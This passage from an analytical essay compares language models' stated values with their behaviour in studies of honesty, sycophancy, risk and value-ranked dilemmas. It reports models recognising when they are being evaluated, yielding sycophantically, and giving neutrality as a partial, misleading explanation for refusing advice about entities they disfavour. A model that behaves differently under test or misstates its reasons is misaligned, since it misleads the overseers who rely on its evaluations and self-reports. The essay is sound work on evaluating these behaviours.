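With a little variation, a correlation can be calculated, but it may not be useful. Suppose the model professes honesty in 990 of 1,000 runs and is honest in 980 of those. In the other 10 runs, it doesn't profess honesty but is honest every time. The rate of match is 98%, while the correlation is about −.01. The correlation can also be high when the rate of match is low. If everyone gives exactly half of what they pledged to charity, pledges and gifts correlate perfectly, although nobody has kept their pledge.

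A high match rate can also mislead if most of the runs were easy. Suppose the model had no reason to lie in 950 of the first 1,000 runs, and all 10 lies came in the other 50. The overall match is still 99%, but the model was honest in only 80% of the runs where it had a reason to lie. The 80% is the relevant figure for anyone relying on the model in such cases.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares models' stated values with their actions using a rate, a distance and a ranking. The distance measures the size of a mismatch, which the rate misses, since a model that slightly distorts the truth and one that invents a whole report can fail equally often. But none of these measures shows whether the stated value affects the action. To test that, researchers have to change how strongly the model endorses the value, then divide the resulting change in conduct by the change in endorsement.

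Here are two invented models, each of which researchers have copied and retrained so that the copy no longer endorses honesty:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest runs, original model | 99% | 90% |
| Honest runs, copy without the endorsement | 97% | 50% |
| Change in honesty / change in endorsement | .02 | .40 |

Model A's honesty hardly depends on its endorsement, while Model B's depends on it heavily, but B lies ten times as often. In humans, changing an intention by one standard deviation changes behavior by an estimated quarter to half of a standard deviation. The models' ratios are in different units, but with equal numbers of runs from the original and the copy, they convert to about .07 for A and .44 for B. Only B meets the human standard for influence, but a bank should still prefer A because it is more reliable.

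As in the experiments on people, the ratio is misleading if the treatment changed more than the endorsement, for example by making B worse at following instructions. A low ratio is also ambiguous, because A may have a second safeguard, like Nora's orders from her doctor.

No single number serves every purpose. The pairings in this table are inferences from these examples, not an established practice:

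| Question | Most useful measure | Fair human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does what a model professes help predict which models, or which runs, will be more honest? | Correlation, if both professions and conduct vary | Correlations from the same tasks and the same kind of comparison |
| Does the endorsement influence conduct? | Causal ratio | Experiments that changed people's intentions or attitudes |
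| Does the model value honesty at all? | Any reliable causal influence, together with other signs of valuing | The least consistent people we would still credit with the value |
| Can people rely on its word? | Failure rate in realistic and difficult cases | The person who would otherwise do the job, if that person's failure rate is itself acceptable |

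## Applying the human standard to current language models

Comparing a language model with the human standard requires a human result measured in much the same way, and few studies provide one. Most of the models below date from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better or worse. Models also often recognize when they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS.

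### Questions about the act itself

The closest counterpart to the human research on intentions is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. The researchers put questions based on the theory of planned behavior to 11 models and gave them four tasks:

- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, rates its confidence, and rates it again on review. "Honesty" here means having confidence that fits the evidence, not telling other people the truth.
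- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, reads an opposing opinion and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
- **Risk:** The model decides how many cards to turn over in a game where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Implicit bias:** The model pairs words with social groups, and the researchers score how far the pairings follow stereotypes.

The researchers asked specific questions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game it was about to play. Each model did each task 54 times, with different standing instructions, random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random its output is). Half of the questionnaires described one policy, such as caution, and half described the opposite. The researchers ran everything twice, once with the questions and the task in the same conversation and once in separate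 conversations.

| Task | Statement | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was .25 across all four tasks and .40 with the implicit bias task excluded. The researchers call .40 human-level, and it is close to the human average of .42 for intentions. But people in the human studies usually acted days or months after they answered, without the questionnaire in front of them, so a model that can still see its own answer should do better than they did.

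If people never forgot their intentions, about 14 of every 100 who intended to act would fail to do so, 7 of every 100 who had no such intention would act anyway, and the correlation between intention and action would be .79. A correlation of .40 is poor by that stricter standard.

Models also differed widely around the average. In the same conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached .75, Qwen3 235B .72 and Llama 4 Maverick .50. Phi-4 scored −.11 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet −.53, so the more Sonnet professed, the less its behavior tended to match. Haiku and Sonnet come from the same company, so a model's developer is a poor guide to whether its words predict its behavior.

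Models' answers to questions about broad personality traits, such as agreeableness, predicted almost nothing about their behavior. On the three tasks other than implicit bias, the most predictive trait correlated only .06 or .07 with behavior. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task within a single model, three were statistically significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance, and only one was in the expected direction. People's answers to such questions are only somewhat more predictive, since broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific act. The .09 correlation across 25 models is therefore less surprising, because that study also compared self-described traits with behavior.

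### When the model can no longer see its answer

Separate conversations are the fairer comparison with the human studies. Excluding implicit bias, the simple average of the correlations in the table falls from .45 to .19, less than half the human figure for intentions.

Honesty showed the strongest link between what models said and what they did, at .53, well above the human average of .30 for attitudes. That link may be easy to find, though, because the conduct measured was largely confidence ratings, which are themselves statements by the model. The researchers also note that a small subset of models accounts for most of the result.

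On sycophancy, the models described their intentions fairly consistently in both arrangements (a correlation of .59), but how often they gave way in one was unrelated to how often they gave way in the other (−.02). For three models, that second correlation was between −.89 and −.96. Reading questions about a policy apparently led models to follow it, a stronger version of the question–behavior effect in people. A developer who asks a model about flattery and then tests it in the same conversation could therefore be badly misled about how it treats a user who never raised the subject.

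Models failed in a different way on implicit bias, making more stereotyped associations when they professed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers say this fits their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But people's professed and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation, around .15 to .25. A professed intention doesn't meet a standard for governing behavior when it accompanies the opposite behavior, even if psychologists can explain why.

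Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66), had a reliably positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Both correlations are above the human average, so on this evidence only these two models reach parity. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14, and those of the other eight models were also indistinguishable from zero or negative.

Even that verdict compares two different kinds of correlation, because the human correlations are across people and Haiku's .65 is across settings of one model. The nearest human equivalent would be to question Nora on 54 days, in different moods, and check whether her lunches vary with her answers. A random seed may also change a model much less than a bad night's sleep changes Nora, which would leave little variation to correlate.

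### The same dilemmas for models and people

Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving people and models the same test. They enrolled 55 people and kept the 47 who passed most of their attention checks. These people and ten models completed a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and then chose what to do in dilemmas taken from Reddit. In one, a mother learns that her son's father plans to introduce the boy to a new partner without consulting her. Each of the four possible responses expressed a different value.

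The correlations between professed and chosen values are similar for people (.41) and models (.32), but both appear to come from group averages. The researchers averaged everyone's questionnaire scores for each value, averaged how often people chose it, and correlated the ten pairs of averages.

The correlation of .41 can't show whether people who care more about security choose the secure option more often, because it is calculated from averages. Reassigning the 47 questionnaires to different people would change neither the averages nor the correlation.

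With only ten data points, both correlations are also very imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about −.30 to .83 for people and from −.39 to .79 for models. The true human correlation could be much higher than the models', much lower, or the same.

Another reason to distrust the averages is that how often people chose a value may depend more on how sensible its options sounded than on how much anyone cared about it. Individuals differed widely, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −.79 to .98, yet the average choices of people and models correlated .99. Perhaps some options were better advice, and both groups chose them for that reason.

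A better analysis would take one value at a time and test whether the people who rated it higher chose it more often. Huang and colleagues have published their data, so this should be possible for the human participants. It would hardly work for the models, because their choices correlated .99 or more with one another. Even a strong result would concern multiple-choice answers to someone else's problem, which have no consequences for the person or model answering.

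### Preferences that predict advice but not effort

Models' stated preferences can closely match their behavior when the statement and the act are nearly the same. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five unnamed models which entity they preferred in every pair from a list of 72. In separate queries, they asked the models which of the two a user should donate to. The correlations between preferences and advice ranged from .94 to .98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were still .80 to .91.

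These numbers exceed every human average for attitudes or intentions described above, but the comparison favors the models. "Which do you prefer?" is almost the same question as "Which should I donate to?", much as a pollster's question is almost the same as the one on the ballot. The request for advice also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their preferences. Each entity's score combined 71 pairings, each repeated five times, so most of the random variation had averaged out. By contrast, the human average of .42 comes mostly from people who answered a few questions and then either acted or didn't.

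Slama and colleagues next tested whether models work harder for the entities they prefer. They gave the models 9,427 reading comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a named entity. Two models did slightly better when they preferred the entity, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear pattern.

In the model with the clearest effect, preference correlated .64 with accuracy, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference no user would notice. Averaging thousands of answers made the pattern easy to see but did not make the effect larger.

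Preferences had no detectable effect on more complex tasks, in which models used tools to research questions or solve computer security puzzles. The researchers compared each model's five favorite entities with its five least favorite. If half of the runs succeeded and the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the research questions and 7 for the security puzzles. These comparisons could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on reading comprehension.

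A model would not necessarily deserve credit for working harder for the entities it prefers. A translator who prefers one charity to another should still translate equally well for both. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may outweigh models' preferences between entities. If so, a model that ignores its preference may be acting on a value that matters more to it, or at least one that its developer trained more heavily.

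### How the permitted answers change the result

All five models in that study had to choose one entity, even if they had no clear preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when models may decline to choose. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each model preferred them. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated the two rankings.

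When models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlations varied widely. The match improved when models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract comparisons and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about .2 to .7. Discarding neutral answers leaves the comparisons on which a model has a firmer opinion. In people, too, attitudes predict behavior better when the person is certain of them.

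When the models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation dropped to near zero or below for many of them. Some were neutral so often that hardly any choices remained for ranking their values. A ranking based on so few choices is mostly noise, so the drop doesn't show that their values had stopped mattering. Even Llama's correlation of .7 rests on only 16 values, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .9.

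The right arrangement depends on how people will use the model. A chatbot can tell someone that a decision depends on her circumstances, but an agent halfway through a task often has to act, and even stopping is a choice. A developer who wants to know how a model's values affect its work as an agent should test it on tasks that offer the same options as that work.

How researchers score a mismatch matters just as much. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* gives GPT-4o-mini an average alignment rate of .56, even though the model's statements about values conflicted with the actions it chose in only 15% of 7,392 comparisons. The rate is an F1 score, which is useful when one kind of answer is rare. Here it counts only cases involving a rejection, so it ignores the many cases in which the model endorsed a value and chose the matching action.

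An F1 of .56 with that many conflicts implies that the model rejected a value in both its words and its choice about 740 times, and endorsed it in both about 5,500 times. Those counts give a correlation of roughly .48, though this is only an estimate because the researchers averaged F1 across scenarios. The same answers produce an 85% match, an F1 of .56 and a correlation that is close to the human averages. If this model counts as badly inconsistent, then people would too, to much the same degree.

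Other results look worse for the models but lack a human comparison. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had four models say which values should guide advice to a user, then write the advice. A separate AI judge identified the values in the advice. The match between the stated and identified values scored between .44 and .48 on a version of F1, compared with about .30 for random answers. Some of the mismatch may come from the judge, which agreed only moderately well with human readers.

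Asking the models to reason first lowered the score for three of the four. They often mentioned values such as achievement or power in their reasoning and then left them out of the advice. This isn't necessarily unique to models, since explaining the reasons for an attitude also weakened its link to behavior in some people. Leaving out a value can also be the right result of thinking about it.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, all 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half of the time. This is weak evidence of hypocrisy because the researchers limited the comparison to dilemmas in which between 30% and 70% of people had preferred the impulsive option, and a careful person might well have preferred it in half of them. Nobody asked these people how impulsive they were, so there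 is no human gap to compare with the models'. A more serious problem is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive advice.

### Changing what a model professes

Some experiments go beyond correlation by changing what a model professes and recording what it does.

The simplest way is to assign the model a character. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* repeated its separate-conversation tests with 30 character descriptions in place of the random settings. The characters made the models' answers more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the cases and more varied in half. But all nine models that had failed before failed again, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38. So the original failures probably did not happen only because the settings were too similar to produce different answers.

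In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to adopt particular traits, such as agreeableness. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable but hardly became more sycophantic. Telling models to be self-controlled also changed their self-descriptions, but it didn't reliably change how many risks they took.

That study's statistics measure how well each score distinguishes the models that received the persona from those that didn't. By a rough conversion, which assumes normally distributed scores and groups of equal size, self-described agreeableness changed by about 2.5 standard deviations. Sycophancy changed by between −0.05 and 0.3 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers worded the persona. Behavior therefore changed by at most about 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in self-description,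 compared with an estimated quarter to half for human intentions.

That is a poor result, but the comparison may be unfair. Agreeableness is a broad trait, and giving in to a stranger's moral opinion is only one way of expressing it. Suppose agreeableness correlates .10 with such conformity in people, and the correlation is entirely causal. We would then expect a change of 2.5 standard deviations in agreeableness to change conformity by only 0.25 standard deviations, which is within the range Han and colleagues found.

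Assigning a model a value can greatly change its choices when the options match that value. Huang and colleagues told four models to act as someone who strongly held a particular value, such as achievement, and then gave them the same kind of dilemma. The researchers chose the target value at random from the four on offer, so a model would have picked it 25% of the time without the instruction. With the instruction, the models picked it at least 85% of the time on average.

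Huang and colleagues emphasize that the models did slightly worse at playing such a person than at identifying the matching option. The difference was at most 6.6 percentage points for any one value, much smaller than the jump from 25% to 85%. But the experiment shows only that models can act on a value when instructed to, which doesn't mean they hold that value themselves.

Reminding a model of its own values would be closer to a test of endorsement. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking of the 16 values in its standing instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking slightly more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models. The researchers cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values and only 4% with six. A long list of abstract values may give a model too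 little guidance about a particular case, just as a woman's approval of birth control was a poor predictor of whether she would take the pill.

None of these experiments kept a model's instructions the same while changing whether it endorses a value. Retraining a copy of the model to stop endorsing the value would be a cleaner test.

### Whether models can report what guides their choices

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to that kind of experiment because its researchers did retrain models. They assigned random weights to the features of various options and trained models on example decisions that followed those weights. In the earlier example of renting a home, a model might learn to give a kitchen three times as much weight as quiet. The researchers checked how far the models' choices reflected the new weights, then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature.

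The models' reports were fairly accurate. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't have found them by guessing what people usually want in a home. Training the models further to describe their weights made the reports more accurate, even for weights they had before the experiment. People choosing between homes also reported their weights well, but they did so without special practice and for preferences of their own, so the two results don't show that models and people are equally good at this.

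They don't show that a model's reports influence its choices, either. Researchers trained a model to choose in a certain way, and it could then describe how it chose. To test whether reports influence choices, they would have to change what the model says about its weights and see whether its choices change to match.

Models disclose some other influences less readily. When Slama and colleagues asked five models for donation advice, all five refused more often when the advice concerned entities they preferred less. Three of them cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals involving their least preferred entities, but in 1% or 2% of those involving their favorites. A neutral model would have no reason to cite neutrality mainly for the entities it preferred less. The neutrality explanation is at best incomplete, like the explanations of the shoppers who never mentioned the stockings' position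 on the table as a reason for their choice.

### The results against the three standards

The table uses three standards: parity with people, a higher bar (a correlation of about .8) that removes human excuses such as forgetting, and a lower bar of some real influence on conduct. "Untested" in the last column means the study measured only whether words and conduct went together.

| Result | Parity with people | Higher bar | Some influence |
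|---|---|---|---|
| Specific questions, same conversation (.40 without implicit bias) | Not a fair comparison, since the answer stays in view | Not met on average; Claude Haiku 4.5 comes close | The questions affected sycophancy, but perhaps as instructions |
| Honesty, separate conversations (.53) | Met, for calibrated confidence | Not met | Untested |
| Risk, separate conversations (.12) | Not met | Not met | Untested |
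| Sycophancy, separate conversations (−.07) | Not met | Not met | Untested |
| Implicit bias, separate conversations (−.66) | Not met; wrong direction | Not met | Untested |
| Questionnaire and dilemmas, Huang and colleagues (.32; people .41) | Undecided, with only ten averages | Undecided | Untested |
| Donation advice, Slama and colleagues (.94 to .98) | Probably met, but on nearly identical questions | Met, with the same reservation | Untested |
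| Effort for preferred entities, Slama and colleagues | No human comparison | Not met | Very slight in two of five models |
| Ranking of 16 values, Mahajan and colleagues | Undecided; depends on the permitted answers | Undecided | Reminding models of their ranking had no reliable effect |
| GPT-4o-mini in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (about .48) | Close to human averages, but no matched human test | Not met | Untested |
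| Agreeable persona, Han and colleagues | Below human intentions; possibly similar to human traits | Not met | Not reliably shown |
| Assigned value, Huang and colleagues (at least 85%, against 25%) | No human comparison | Doesn't apply to an assigned role | Shown for an instruction, not for an endorsement |
| Reports of decision weights, *Self-Interpretability* | No matched human test | Undecided | Untested; the training changed the choices, and the reports reflected them |
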